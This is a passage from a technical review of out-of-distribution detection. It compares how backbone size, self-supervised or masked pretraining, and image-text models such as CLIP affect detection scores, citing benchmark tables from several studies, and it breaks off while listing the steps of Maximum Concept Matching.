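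On the ImageNet-200 tests, Mahalanobis distance beat ReSCOPED by 9.3 points with the small backbone, ReSCOPED led by 3.7 points with the base one, and the two were within 0.5 points of each other with the large one. Barkley and colleagues conclude that large backbones make the difference between ID and OOD inputs detectable by both kinds of detector. They don't think the features simply become more Gaussian. In their plots for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the ID features spread out as the backbone grows, but the OOD features move farther outward.

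The other image tests provide little evidence that the gap shrinks as models grow. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the detectors are within half a point of each other at every size. On SVHN, the gap grows from 0.3 points with the small backbone to 1.4 with the large one. Both detectors work on features without using labels, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether a distance score will agree with a confidence score.

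Results for language models are also mixed. Barkley and colleagues used frozen Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and averaged the feature vectors of all the tokens in each text. On CLINC150, where the ID inputs are requests that a virtual assistant can handle, AUROC with Mahalanobis distance rose with model size from 85.6% to 86.7% to 90.3%, and ReSCOPED was within a point of it at every size. On SST, where sentences from film reviews are ID and text from other sources is OOD, AUROC with Mahalanobis distance was 93.9%, 93.4% and 95.1%. ReSCOPED rose from 76.4% with the smallest model to 94.9% with the largest. However, frozen BERT, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters, reached 96.5% on SST with Mahalanobis distance, higher than all three Qwen3 models.

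### Size series among ImageNet classifiers

Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet-1k classifiers, including several families whose members differ mainly in size and do not share a teacher. The next table gives average FPR95 in percent over the five OOD sets, from the smallest model to the largest. Lower FPR95 means better detection. M stands for medium and H for huge. EfficientNetV2 is a family of convolutional networks.

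| Family and sizes | Data before the final ImageNet-1k training | Normalised Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 (T, B, L) | ImageNet-21k | 28.6, 21.0, 18.8 | 44.7, 36.5, 35.0 | 37.3, 27.2, 27.0 |
| AugReg ViT (T, S, B, L) | ImageNet-21k | 48.0, 31.7, 28.3, 23.9 | 70.7, 57.0, 46.5, 40.2 | 55.3, 38.9, 33.7, 29.4 |
| DeiT3 (S, B, L) | ImageNet-21k | 42.4, 32.5, 30.1 | 60.5, 55.9, 55.0 | 53.3, 54.7, 45.5 |
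| CLIP ViT (B, L, H) | LAION-2B and ImageNet-12k | 28.1, 22.4, 22.0 | 42.2, 31.5, 32.0 | 37.7, 25.2, 26.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (T, B, L) | None | 44.4, 37.5, 36.2 | 60.5, 58.8, 58.6 | 66.1, 70.8, 68.0 |
| DeiT3 (S, B, L) | None | 46.5, 46.7, 39.7 | 56.9, 59.7, 60.3 | 54.0, 82.3, 80.5 |
| ResNet (50, 101, 152 layers) | None | 52.0, 43.5, 38.3 | 72.0, 67.7, 66.4 | 95.9, 82.8, 82.1 |
| EfficientNetV2 (S, M, L) | None | 40.2, 37.1, 34.6 | 59.3, 57.0, 57.1 | 71.0, 69.3, 74.2 |

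With normalised Mahalanobis distance, the largest model beats the smallest in all eight families. Most of the improvement usually comes from the first increase in size. ConvNeXtV2 with ImageNet-21k gains 7.6 points from tiny to base and 2.2 from base to large. The CLIP models level off almost completely, as the huge ViT is only 0.4 points better than the large one with about twice as many parameters. SwinV2 trained on ImageNet-1k alone, which is not in the table, gets slightly worse with size, going from 38.9% at small to 40.1% at base.

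The benefit of a larger model depends much more on the pretraining data for the confidence scores than for normalised Mahalanobis distance. This comparison excludes AugReg because its tiny model makes the range of sizes unusually wide. In the other three families with extra data, going from the smallest model to the largest lowers FPR95 by an average of 9 points with normalised Mahalanobis distance, 8 with maximum softmax probability and 10 with energy. In the four families trained on ImageNet-1k alone, it lowers FPR95 by an average of 9 points with normalised Mahalanobis distance and 2 with maximum softmax probability, but raises it by about 4 with energy. A larger network therefore seems to need more data before its confidence becomes a better guide to OOD inputs, although this comparison covers only seven families.

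DeiT3 trained on ImageNet-1k alone is the clearest case of larger models getting worse at detection, but this holds only for confidence scores. ImageNet accuracy rises from 83.4% for the small model to 85.8% for the large one, while FPR95 rises from 56.9% to 60.3% with maximum softmax probability and from 54.0% to 80.5% with energy. The large model's features are still better for detection, as distance scores show. FPR95 with nearest-neighbour distance falls from 69.8% to 54.0%, and detection with normalised Mahalanobis distance also improves overall.

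The DeiT3 results also show that a more accurate classifier is not necessarily a better detector. Li and colleagues plotted the accuracy of 54 ImageNet classifiers against their AUROC with maximum softmax probability. AUROC rose roughly with accuracy among the weaker classifiers, but on the near-OOD set ImageNet-OOD it varied more widely among classifiers with accuracies of about 75% or more. All 44 of Müller and Hein's classifiers have accuracies in that range.

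### Better recognition is a separate result

Some well-known scaling results measure out-of-distribution generalisation, the ability to label unusual images of known classes correctly. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), accuracy on ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, rose from 57.8% for a base-size ViT to 65.7% for a large one and 74.6% for one with 22 billion parameters, all at the same image resolution.

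*An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023) found a similar trend across 100 pretrained models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on some styles of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested it on another style, such as paintings. Larger models were generally more accurate on the new style and better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

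Neither result shows that larger models detect new classes better. For the bird app, generalisation means naming a robin correctly in a blurred photograph, while detection means flagging a parakeet as a species that isn't on the list. A classifier can be well calibrated on blurred robins and still assign high confidence to its labels for parakeets. Better generalisation could still help a detector indirectly, because a backbone that represents blurred and sharp robins similarly should cause fewer false alarms.

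### Why a larger model can detect worse

When a larger model is worse at detecting out-of-distribution images, the cause may be the score used. With the original Mahalanobis distance, the ConvNeXtV2 models pretrained on ImageNet-21k have FPR95s of 32.5%, 25.0% and 27.8%, from smallest to largest, so the large model is worse than the base one. The gap is wider with ViM, a score that combines logits with a measure of unusual features, which gives 27.0%, 22.4% and 28.7%. But normalising the features lowers the large model's FPR95 to 18.8%, the best of the three models. On NINCO, the same change lowers it from 34.6% to 18.4%. The large model's features therefore already contained the information needed to reject the additional images.

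Longer feature vectors can also make an OOD signal harder to find. A small ViT produces 384 numbers per image, a base one 768 and a large one 1,024, and Mahalanobis distance adds up the deviations in every direction. Suppose that ID features follow a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, and that OOD features have the same distribution but with their mean shifted by $\delta$ in a single direction. The squared distance from the ID centre averages $d$ for ID inputs and $d + \delta^2$ for OOD inputs. When $d$ is large,

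$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{2\sqrt{d + \delta^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A shift of five standard deviations gives an AUROC of about 73% with 384 dimensions, 67% with 768 and 65% with 1,024. A detector that used only the shifted direction would be almost perfect at every size.

In this model, $\delta^2$ has to grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ to keep AUROC constant. The near-OOD results for DINOv3 suggest that its larger models add more than enough useful signal to offset the extra dimensions. AUROC may decline on SVHN because the larger models add too little signal there, but Barkley and colleagues did not test that explanation.

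Larger models can also get worse through double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. Error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough capacity to fit every training example. In *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in OOD detection with convolutional networks and transformers.

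The theoretical analysis uses a linear model that fits $n$ noisy examples with $p$ input features. When $p$ is much smaller than $n$, the fit averages out much of the noise. When $p$ is close to $n$, the model can match every noisy example, but usually only with very large weights. When $p$ exceeds $n$, many exact fits exist, and the standard solution is the one with the smallest weights. Very large weights can turn small differences between inputs into extreme outputs for both ID and OOD inputs, so confidence is a poor way to tell them apart when $p$ is close to $n$.

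Ben Ammar and colleagues also found cases where a model below the threshold detected OOD inputs better than a much larger one above it. They propose choosing between the two based on the degree of neural collapse, a tendency for each class's features to cluster tightly late in training.

Double descent may matter little when choosing a public backbone. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) lists it among phenomena with limited practical relevance, partly because researchers no longer expect to see it when training uses techniques such as early stopping. The size series above don't show whether it matters, since three or four models are too few to trace a curve with two descents.

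More ID training data can also weaken a detector that relies on disagreement between models. An ensemble, for example, contains several separately trained networks and treats an input as OOD if their predictions differ. Li and colleagues studied a simplified version with a frozen ResNet-18 and a range of plausible final layers that separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training examples, the plausible layers became more alike and detection got worse, approaching the result for a single layer. The backbone stayed the same size, so the experiment doesn't show that disagreement disappears in larger models.

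### Is there a ceiling?

Li and colleagues argue that scaling cannot remove all detection errors. They treat the AUROC of their linear oracle as a limit on what any score could achieve with the same features. If $A$ stands for AUROC, the error of Mahalanobis distance splits into three parts:

$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = (1 - A_{\text{oracle}}) + (A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{selected}}) + (A_{\text{selected}} - A_{\text{Maha}}).$$

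Here $A_{\text{selected}}$ is the result for Mahalanobis distance restricted to a small set of feature directions. Li and colleagues found these directions by running principal component analysis on the ID and OOD features together and keeping the number of components (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave the highest AUROC.

They attribute $1 - A_{\text{oracle}}$ to indistinguishable features, which occur when the backbone gives ID and OOD images very similar features. The ResNet-18 that confused dogs with cats had this problem. They attribute $A_{\text{selected}} - A_{\text{Maha}}$ to irrelevant features, which occur when the backbone separates the two groups but the distance also counts many directions that don't separate them. The five-standard-deviation shift in the calculation above is an extreme example. The remaining term covers anything else that the oracle can use but the restricted distance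 can't.

Improving detection requires a different backbone if the features of OOD and in-distribution inputs are indistinguishable, but a better score or some knowledge of the OOD inputs if the problem is irrelevant features. Selecting feature directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four backbones trained on ImageNet-1k. For the two ViTs among them, irrelevant features explained almost the entire gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

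The scaling test used twelve backbones:

- ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, trained on ImageNet-1k
- small and base ViTs trained on ImageNet-1k labels
- small and base ViTs trained on ImageNet-1k with DINO
- base and large CLIP models, and a base CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k
- base and giant DINOv2 models, trained on 142 million images

On Textures and iNaturalist, selecting directions beat the best ordinary score by a wide margin, even with the largest models.

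The oracle's slow improvement on ImageNet-OOD is weak evidence about the effect of size, because architecture, pretraining data and objective also change across this list. Only the two DINOv2 models show the effect of size with that method and dataset, and two points can't show whether the error is approaching a floor.

The error of over 5% that remained with the giant DINOv2 model is not a strict limit either, because a linear oracle can fail completely where a curved boundary would succeed. Suppose the OOD inputs in the toy model form a third cluster at (0, 0), midway between the two ID classes and with the same spread. The ID and OOD data are then each symmetric about the origin, so every linear classifier has an AUROC of exactly 50%. But a detector that flags points whose first coordinate is close to zero has an AUROC of 85.5%. Real feature vectors have hundreds of dimensions, which gives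 a linear classifier many more ways to separate the groups, so the oracle is probably much closer to the true limit there. Mislabelled test images could also account for some of the remaining error.

Ordinary scores still make many errors on the largest backbone. With the giant DINOv2 model, maximum softmax probability has an FPR95 of 56.2% on ImageNet-OOD and 48.0% on Textures. Switching to the maximum logit on the same backbone lowers those figures to 44.8% and 34.4%.

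## How do self-supervised and masked-modelling backbones compare?

Among frozen backbones, DINOv2 separates new classes from ImageNet-1k better than CLIP-style models and masked autoencoders do. Masked modelling has also produced excellent detectors, but the best of them were also trained with labels. Without labels, features from masked modelling can be no better than guessing.

### What each objective rewards

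A backbone keeps the information that lowers its training loss, and each objective makes different information worth keeping. In DINO, the student and the teacher each turn a crop of the image into probabilities over tens of thousands of outputs, none of which has an assigned meaning. With $p_t$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_s$ for the student's, the student minimises

$$L_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_k p_t(k) \log p_s(k).$$

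The student's crop may show only a wing while the teacher's shows the whole bird. To match the teacher, the student has to encode what the two crops share, which is usually the kind of object. It doesn't need position or scale for this, and exact shades help little because training also alters the colours at random.

This suits the detection of unseen classes because the differences a backbone learns don't depend on a list of labels. When a DINO backbone trains on pictures of cats and dogs, no shared label groups them together, and giving them different outputs makes it easier to match crops of the same picture. It might still have difficulty separating two bird species that differ mainly in colour.

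Contrastive learning of views, which MoCo v3 uses, also brings two altered copies of an image together, but it pushes other images away at the same time. If $s_+$ is the similarity between the two copies and $s_j$ is the similarity to another image $j$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. The push on each other image is proportional to its share of the denominator, so lookalikes get most of it. Suppose a photograph of a robin has a similarity of 0.8 to its own second copy, 0.7 to a different robin and 0.1 to a bus, with $\tau = 0.2$. The other robin's share is 37% and the bus's is 2%, so the loss pushes the robin away 20 times as hard.

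Pushing similar images apart should help with near-OOD inputs such as the escaped parakeet. But a contrastive loss pushes a second robin away from the first just as it pushes a parakeet away. Photographs of one ID class can therefore end up spread out, which makes it harder to detect an OOD image among them with a distance score. DINO's loss doesn't push images apart, although several of the papers below call DINO contrastive.

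The loss of a masked autoencoder (MAE) is the average squared error between predicted and true pixels over the set $M$ of hidden patches:

$$L_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2.$$

The masked-modelling loss weights every hidden patch equally, so if a bird covers a tenth of the photograph, about nine tenths of the terms concern leaves, branches and sky. Good predictions require information about lighting, texture and where edges run, along with some knowledge of what birds look like. But nothing in the loss brings the features of a robin in snow closer to those of a robin on a lawn. The features may record the species and still place a robin and a parakeet on the same branch closer together than two robins in different gardens. A distance score that uses every feature direction is then less reliable, because it includes differences unrelated to species.

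BEiT predicts codes in place of pixels. A separate network, the tokeniser, supplies the correct code $v_i$ for each patch. Given the masked image $x^M$, BEiT maximises

$$\sum_{i \in M} \log p(v_i \mid x^M).$$

Predicting a code does not require the exact brightness of every pixel, so BEiT can devote less of its capacity to fine detail. However, the original tokeniser learned its codes by compressing and reconstructing images, so they capture the local appearance of a patch but contain little information about the object's class. EVA02 instead predicts the features of a CLIP-style model, which already contain information about kinds of objects.

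DINOv2 combines view matching with masking. In addition to DINO's loss, it uses a task called iBOT, in which the student receives an image with some patches hidden and is trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs for those patches. These outputs result from view matching, so they are a more abstract target than pixels. In principle, the backbone learns to group images by content while keeping local detail.

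### Six frozen backbones

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared six frozen ViT-B backbones with ImageNet-1k as ID: DINO, DINOv2, MAE, OpenAI's CLIP, its open reproduction OpenCLIP, and SigLIP. They used four standard OOD sets (iNaturalist, Textures, and the scene-photograph collections SUN and Places) and two they considered harder (NINCO and ImageNet-O). They scored DINO, DINOv2 and MAE by nearest-neighbour distance. For the three CLIP-style models, they also tried maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and energy, and reported the best result.

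DINOv2 beat the other five by a wide margin. Its average FPR95 on the four standard sets was 29.3%, compared with 54.2% for SigLIP. The choice of scores favoured the CLIP-style models, so it can't explain this lead. The amount of data can't explain it either, since CLIP trained on almost three times as many images as DINOv2.

The comparison with MAE is less informative about objectives, partly because the original MAE trained only on ImageNet-1k, about a hundredth of DINOv2's data. Nearest-neighbour distance also depends most on the feature directions that vary most, which is a disadvantage for a backbone whose features vary mainly with lighting and background. A score that rescales directions, or a linear probe, might have performed better with the same features.

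Zhao and colleagues also report confidence scores for DINOv2. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Score on DINOv2 | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 3.0 | 36.0 | 42.8 | 35.3 | 29.3 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 9.1 | 49.5 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 40.9 |
| Maximum logit | 8.2 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 54.3 | 41.7 |
| Energy | 13.2 | 61.6 | 66.6 | 66.4 | 52.0 |

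All four scores detect the plant images of iNaturalist well. On the other three sets, even nearest-neighbour distance misclassifies more than a third of the OOD images as in-distribution. The average therefore depends heavily on which sets a benchmark includes.

A supervised model, which the study lists as pretrained on ImageNet-1k, averaged 38.0% with nearest-neighbour distance, worse than DINOv2 but much better than SigLIP. SigLIP's training on a huge web collection was evidently not enough to beat training on ordinary labels in this test, at least with these scores. Scores that use text prompts narrow the gap considerably.

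In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that DINOv2's lead over the best CLIP-based method grew when the OOD classes were more closely related to the ID ones. They picked 1,000 random classes from Open Images as ID and another 1,000 as OOD, then built a harder OOD set from classes that share a broader category with the ID ones, as parakeets do with garden birds. DINOv2 with nearest-neighbour distance had an FPR95 of 8.2% on the random OOD classes and 17.2% on the related ones. The best CLIP-based method, which learns extra text prompts, had 9.9% and 29.9%.

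Zhao and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training signal. A caption describes the image as a whole, so training on captions does little to make the model keep the small details that separate related classes, while DINOv2's masked task rewards those details. This explanation fits the results, but the study doesn't isolate the masked task. DINOv2 also differs from the original DINO in its data and training recipe, so a more direct test would be to train DINOv2 without the masked task (iBOT).

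### Is 8.9% on the hard sets believable?

In the same study, DINOv2 had an average FPR95 of 8.9% on ImageNet-O and NINCO, compared with 77.2% for SigLIP. Surprisingly, DINOv2's error rate on these hard sets was less than a third of its rate on the standard ones. In the Open Images experiment, its error rate doubled on the harder set.

Part of the explanation may be that ImageNet-O was built from images that fooled existing classifiers. A backbone that never trained on ImageNet labels has different weaknesses, so the same images may not be hard for it. The standard sets may also be harder than they appear, because a photograph of a street or kitchen from Places can contain objects from ImageNet-1k classes, and a detector that accepts it as in-distribution is still marked wrong.

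Neither point does much to explain a low error rate on NINCO, whose images were checked by hand. If the average over NINCO and ImageNet-O is 8.9%, the NINCO figure can be at most 17.8%, and only if DINOv2 made no errors on ImageNet-O. A frozen base-size model with a simpler score would therefore have to do better on NINCO than the large ConvNeXtV2 with ImageNet-21k pretraining, which reached 18.4% and was one of the best of Müller and Hein's 44 classifiers.

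The benchmark results of Zhang and colleagues support the ranking but not the number. They compared three ViT-B models on ImageNet-1k: a supervised classifier, CLIP used zero-shot (with class names as captions) and DINOv2 with a linear probe. DINOv2 had a higher AUROC than the supervised model on both near-OOD and far-OOD sets, whether they scored images by maximum softmax probability or maximum logit. Its AUROC was still higher when they added corrupted and restyled ID images. CLIP was clearly better than the supervised model only on the far-OOD sets.

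This result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that DINOv2 copes well with hard OOD images and that CLIP-style models lose much of their advantage on them. But this experiment used NINCO and SSB-hard as its near-OOD group, measured AUROC and used two confidence scores, so it does little to test the FPR95 of 8.9% with nearest neighbours. Results from two research groups support the ranking, but the 8.9% needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

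### The case for masked modelling

In *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) concluded instead that masked modelling is the best pretraining for this task. They argue that classification encourages shortcuts. A network trained to tell cats from dogs can rely on pointed ears, and will then mistake a fox for a cat. Masked modelling sometimes hides the ears and also trains the network to reconstruct the rest of the image, so the network has to learn more about what ID images look like.

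Their detector, MOOD, has four stages:

1. Pretrain a ViT with BEiT's masked task on ImageNet-21k.
2. Train it to predict the ImageNet-21k labels.
3. Fine-tune it on the labels of the ID data.
4. Score test images by Mahalanobis distance.

The next table compares this pipeline with two other kinds of pretraining. It gives AUROC in percent, averaged over three OOD sets for each CIFAR dataset and seven for ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet.

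| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 98.5 | 86.7 | 98.8 |
| MoCo v3 | 93.6 | 75.8 | 86.0 |
| Masked modelling (MOOD) | 99.7 | 97.0 | 98.9 |

MOOD ranks first in every column, but its second stage is supervised training on ImageNet-21k. Comparing it with classification therefore shows how much masked modelling helps when added before supervised training. It adds 10 points on CIFAR-100, about one on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on ImageNet-30.

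Even the gain on CIFAR-100 depends on the baseline. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, MOOD scored 98.3%, compared with 93.5% for its own classification baseline and about 96% for Fort and colleagues' earlier supervised models. Some of the two- or three-point lead over those earlier models may come from size, because MOOD used a large ViT with 24 layers, twice as many as a ViT-B.

### Masked pretraining without the labels

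Li, Chen and colleagues also tested MOOD with some stages removed, which shows how much the masked task contributes on its own. The table again gives average AUROC in percent. The averages are calculated from the results on individual OOD sets, because three of the published averages do not match those results.

| Training before scoring | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked modelling only | 74.5 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
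| Masked, then ImageNet-21k labels | 93.1 | 78.2 | 98.5 |
| Masked, then ID labels | 97.0 | 89.6 | 93.7 |
| Masked, then both sets of labels | 99.7 | 97.0 | 98.9 |

With masked modelling only, detection on ImageNet-30 is no better than chance. AUROC is far below chance on some of its OOD sets, at 28.6% for flowers and 29.4% for textures, so the detector usually ranks those images as more typical than the ID images. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, AUROC is 42.2%.

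The masked-only features did very well on one OOD set, the scene photographs of LSUN, with an AUROC of 98.5% against CIFAR-10 and 96.0% against CIFAR-100. These scores may reflect image artefacts more than the scenes themselves. MOOD cites an earlier detection paper as its source for LSUN, and Zhang and colleagues exclude that paper's resized version of LSUN because its images contain obvious artefacts. Features that record local appearance would pick up such artefacts well.

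These results suggest that masked modelling stores a lot of information about an image without arranging it by class, and that labelled training then rearranges it. This would also explain why a plain MAE can do poorly when frozen while a masked model with labelled training does very well. The results are hard to reconcile with the argument about shortcuts, because if masked modelling alone taught the network what ID images look like, the masked-only features should have worked.

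In one-class detection, a single class is ID and every other class is OOD. For their one-class experiment on ImageNet-30, Li, Chen and colleagues skipped MOOD's second stage, which uses the ImageNet-21k labels, so that the network would not learn the labels of the OOD classes. They fine-tuned the masked model on the one ID class. Because every image then has the same label, they softened the labels to keep the loss from vanishing. AUROC rose from 75.2% to 92.0%. The best earlier method, CSI, which uses contrastive learning, had reached 91.6%. On CIFAR-10 and the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, MOOD did use the ImageNet-21k labels, and it beat CSI by 3.5 and 5.2 points respectively.

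With ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution dataset, the full MOOD pipeline had an average AUROC of 89.1% on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, DINOv2 averaged about 92.5% on the same four collections, with a frozen backbone and a nearest-neighbour score that used no ImageNet labels. The two papers may differ in details of preparation, but DINOv2's higher average would be surprising if masked modelling were the decisive factor.

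### MOODv2 and its baselines

A follow-up, *MOODv2* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), made the same claim with newer models and more scores. It compared five ViT-B/16 backbones, using ImageNet-1k as ID and Textures, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O as OOD. BEiTv2 is a later version of BEiT with a different tokeniser. The table shows average AUROC in percent for maximum softmax probability, for Mahalanobis distance and for the best of eight scores.

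| Backbone | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 76.8 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.9 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| DINOv2 | 51.8 | 62.0 | 67.6 |
| BEiTv2 | 88.8 | 93.5 | 95.4 |
| BEiT | 89.0 | 94.4 | 95.7 |

The two masked models lead by 14 points, and DINOv2 comes last. *MOODv2* describes all five backbones as pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. One stage of its algorithm trains the model to classify the pretraining set using its labels, so BEiT apparently learned from ImageNet-21k labels here too. As in the first paper, the result is for masked modelling followed by extensive supervised training.

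The supervised baseline looks unusually weak. With Mahalanobis distance, its average FPR95 is 74% on Textures, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. Müller and Hein's AugReg ViT-B, trained on ImageNet-1k alone, had an average of 49.6% with Mahalanobis distance, even though that average also included the two harder near-OOD sets. A supervised model that had actually benefited from ImageNet-21k should have an FPR95 well below 74%.

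BEiT loses most of its lead against stronger baselines. Its average FPR95 on those three sets is 13.4% with ViM, which uses both logits and features. The ten models with ImageNet-21k pretraining in Müller and Hein's paired comparison, some of which were small, averaged 17% on the same sets with normalised Mahalanobis distance. BEiT is still a very good detector, but differences in training recipe alone can produce a gap of this size.

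*MOODv2*'s low result for DINOv2 conflicts with the other studies. On iNaturalist, with maximum softmax probability as the OOD score, *MOODv2* reports an AUROC of 62.1%, while Zhao and colleagues report 98.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2 outperformed a supervised ViT on their far-OOD sets, which are three of the four sets in *MOODv2*. Barkley and colleagues also had good results with a frozen DINOv2 on CIFAR.

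The tested model may differ from the released DINOv2. The released base-size version has 14-pixel patches and was trained on 142 million images, but *MOODv2* describes a model with 16-pixel patches and ImageNet-21k pretraining. Fine-tuning might also have damaged the model's features, or its input images might have been prepared incorrectly. A poor classification head alone cannot explain the result, because Mahalanobis distance, which does not use the head, also did badly. Whatever the cause, the figure is not good evidence against DINOv2.

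*MOODv2* also reports an AUROC of 99.98% with CIFAR-10 as ID and no fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. That test barely distinguishes the pretraining objectives, since all five backbones reached at least 99.6% with their best score. CIFAR-10 images are tiny and look blurred when enlarged, while the OOD sets contain ordinary photographs, so a detector could classify nearly every image correctly from the blur alone.

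The paper also argues that masked models reconstruct ID images well and OOD images badly. For example, they add natural-looking shadows to flat textures and make sketches smoother and brighter. But these images are far-OOD. A model that has learned to fill in feathers and leaves would probably reconstruct a parakeet about as well as a robin, even if only robins are an ID class, so the reconstruction error is weak evidence about near-OOD detection.

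### A partial test with ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt and ConvNeXtV2 are trained on the same labels, but ConvNeXtV2 first learns to fill in masked parts of images. It also has an extra normalisation layer, so the two networks differ in architecture as well as pretraining. Among Müller and Hein's base-size models, ConvNeXtV2 has a lower average FPR95 than ConvNeXt, both without ImageNet-21k (37.5% vs 44.6%) and with it (21.0% vs 24.3%).

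ConvNeXtV2 therefore makes about 15% fewer errors in both cases. If the new layer helps at all, masked pretraining accounts for only part of this reduction. With ImageNet-21k, the ConvNeXtV2 model also uses higher-resolution images, which may explain some of the reduction too.

Adding ImageNet-21k lowered ConvNeXt's FPR95 by 20 points, while switching to ConvNeXtV2 on ImageNet-1k alone lowered it by seven. Masked pretraining looks like a useful addition to labelled data but a poor replacement for it. The seven-point gain is still worthwhile where labels are scarce, because the masked stage needs no extra labels and, in this case, no extra images.

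### A cross-check from factory inspection

In industrial anomaly detection, a related task with its own literature, a system is given images of flawless products, such as screws and circuit boards, and must then flag scratches, stains and missing parts. These methods also rely on pretrained backbones, so their results can be used to check the ranking of backbones without involving ImageNet classes.

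Zhai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison in *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors*. Their detector, FoundAD, trains a small network on top of a frozen backbone. During training, they paste artificial defects onto pictures of flawless products, and the network learns to turn the features of the damaged picture back into those of the original. At test time, a patch is probably defective if the network changes its features a lot. The score for the whole image is the average over the ten patches whose features change most.

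The table compares seven backbones on MVTec-AD, a standard collection of 15 kinds of objects and surfaces, with only one flawless example of each kind for training. It gives AUROC in percent for deciding whether an image contains a defect and for deciding which pixels belong to it.

| Backbone | Whole image | Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 96.1 | 96.8 |
| DINOv2 | 95.2 | 96.4 |
| DINO and SigLIP features combined | 92.5 | 93.1 |
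| DINO | 88.3 | 96.2 |
| SigLIP | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| CLIP | 79.0 | 90.9 |
| WideResNet, a convolutional network | 73.1 | 89.4 |

DINOv2 again beats SigLIP and CLIP. The original DINO roughly matches SigLIP on whole images and is far ahead at the pixel level, even though it trained on a tiny fraction of the data. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a backbone does not need text to be good at this task. SigLIP is better than CLIP at judging whole images but worse at locating the defect.

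Defect detection is only a limited guide to detecting new classes, because a scratched screw is still a screw, and the detector needs local detail more than a representation of object kinds. Zhai and colleagues got their best results from the tenth of DINOv3's 12 layers and worse results from the final layer, whose features are more abstract. Their comparison does not include MAE or BEiT either, so it supports DINO-style training over image-text training but does not show how well masked modelling alone would work.

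Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All*, start from a self-supervised ViT for a similar reason, citing evidence that its features transfer to inspection better than those of supervised ImageNet models. They train a decoder to reconstruct the features of flawless products, then flag regions where the reconstruction fails. They use features from layers 3 to 10 of a 12-layer ViT, which also leaves out the most abstract features.

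Even without Guo and colleagues' improvements, a plain version of the detector reached an image-level AUROC of 98.7% on MVTec-AD and 96.2% on VisA, another inspection benchmark. Five additions to the training and the decoder raised these to 99.7% and 98.9%. Guo and colleagues also found that results on MVTec-AD improve with the quality of the pretrained model, although so little room remains above 99% that good backbones can no longer differ much on this benchmark.

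## How do image-text models such as CLIP detect novel inputs?

An image-text model can compare an image with the names of the ID classes, so it can compute an OOD score without any ID images. This works well when OOD images are unlike every ID class. Detection is much weaker for near-OOD images, which resemble ID classes, unless the detector is also given names for the things it should reject, and finding those names is the main difficulty.

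### Images and captions in one space

CLIP's two encoders turn a photograph into a vector $h$ and a caption into a vector $e$ with the same number of entries. Training uses the contrastive loss from the previous section with captions in place of second copies, so it moves each photograph's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

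A trained image-text model places photographs of robins closer to captions about robins than to other captions. The vector for "a photo of a robin" can therefore replace the class mean that a distance score would otherwise compute from labelled robin photographs. The bird app's developers could add a 201st species by typing its name. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) calls a detector zero-shot if it uses no ID images in training or inference.

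Cosine similarities between images and texts fall in a narrow range, typically from about 0.1 for mismatched pairs to about 0.3 for matching ones, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*. Detection scores therefore have to rely on small differences.

### Maximum Concept Matching

The standard names-only score is Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), from Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. It has four steps:

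1. Write a prompt for each of the $K$ ID classes, such as "this is a photo of a robin", and encode it as $e_c$.
2. Encode the test image as $h$ and compute $s_c = \cos(h, e_c)$ for every class.
3. Apply a softmax with temperature $\tau$ to the similarities.
4. Take the largest result as the score:

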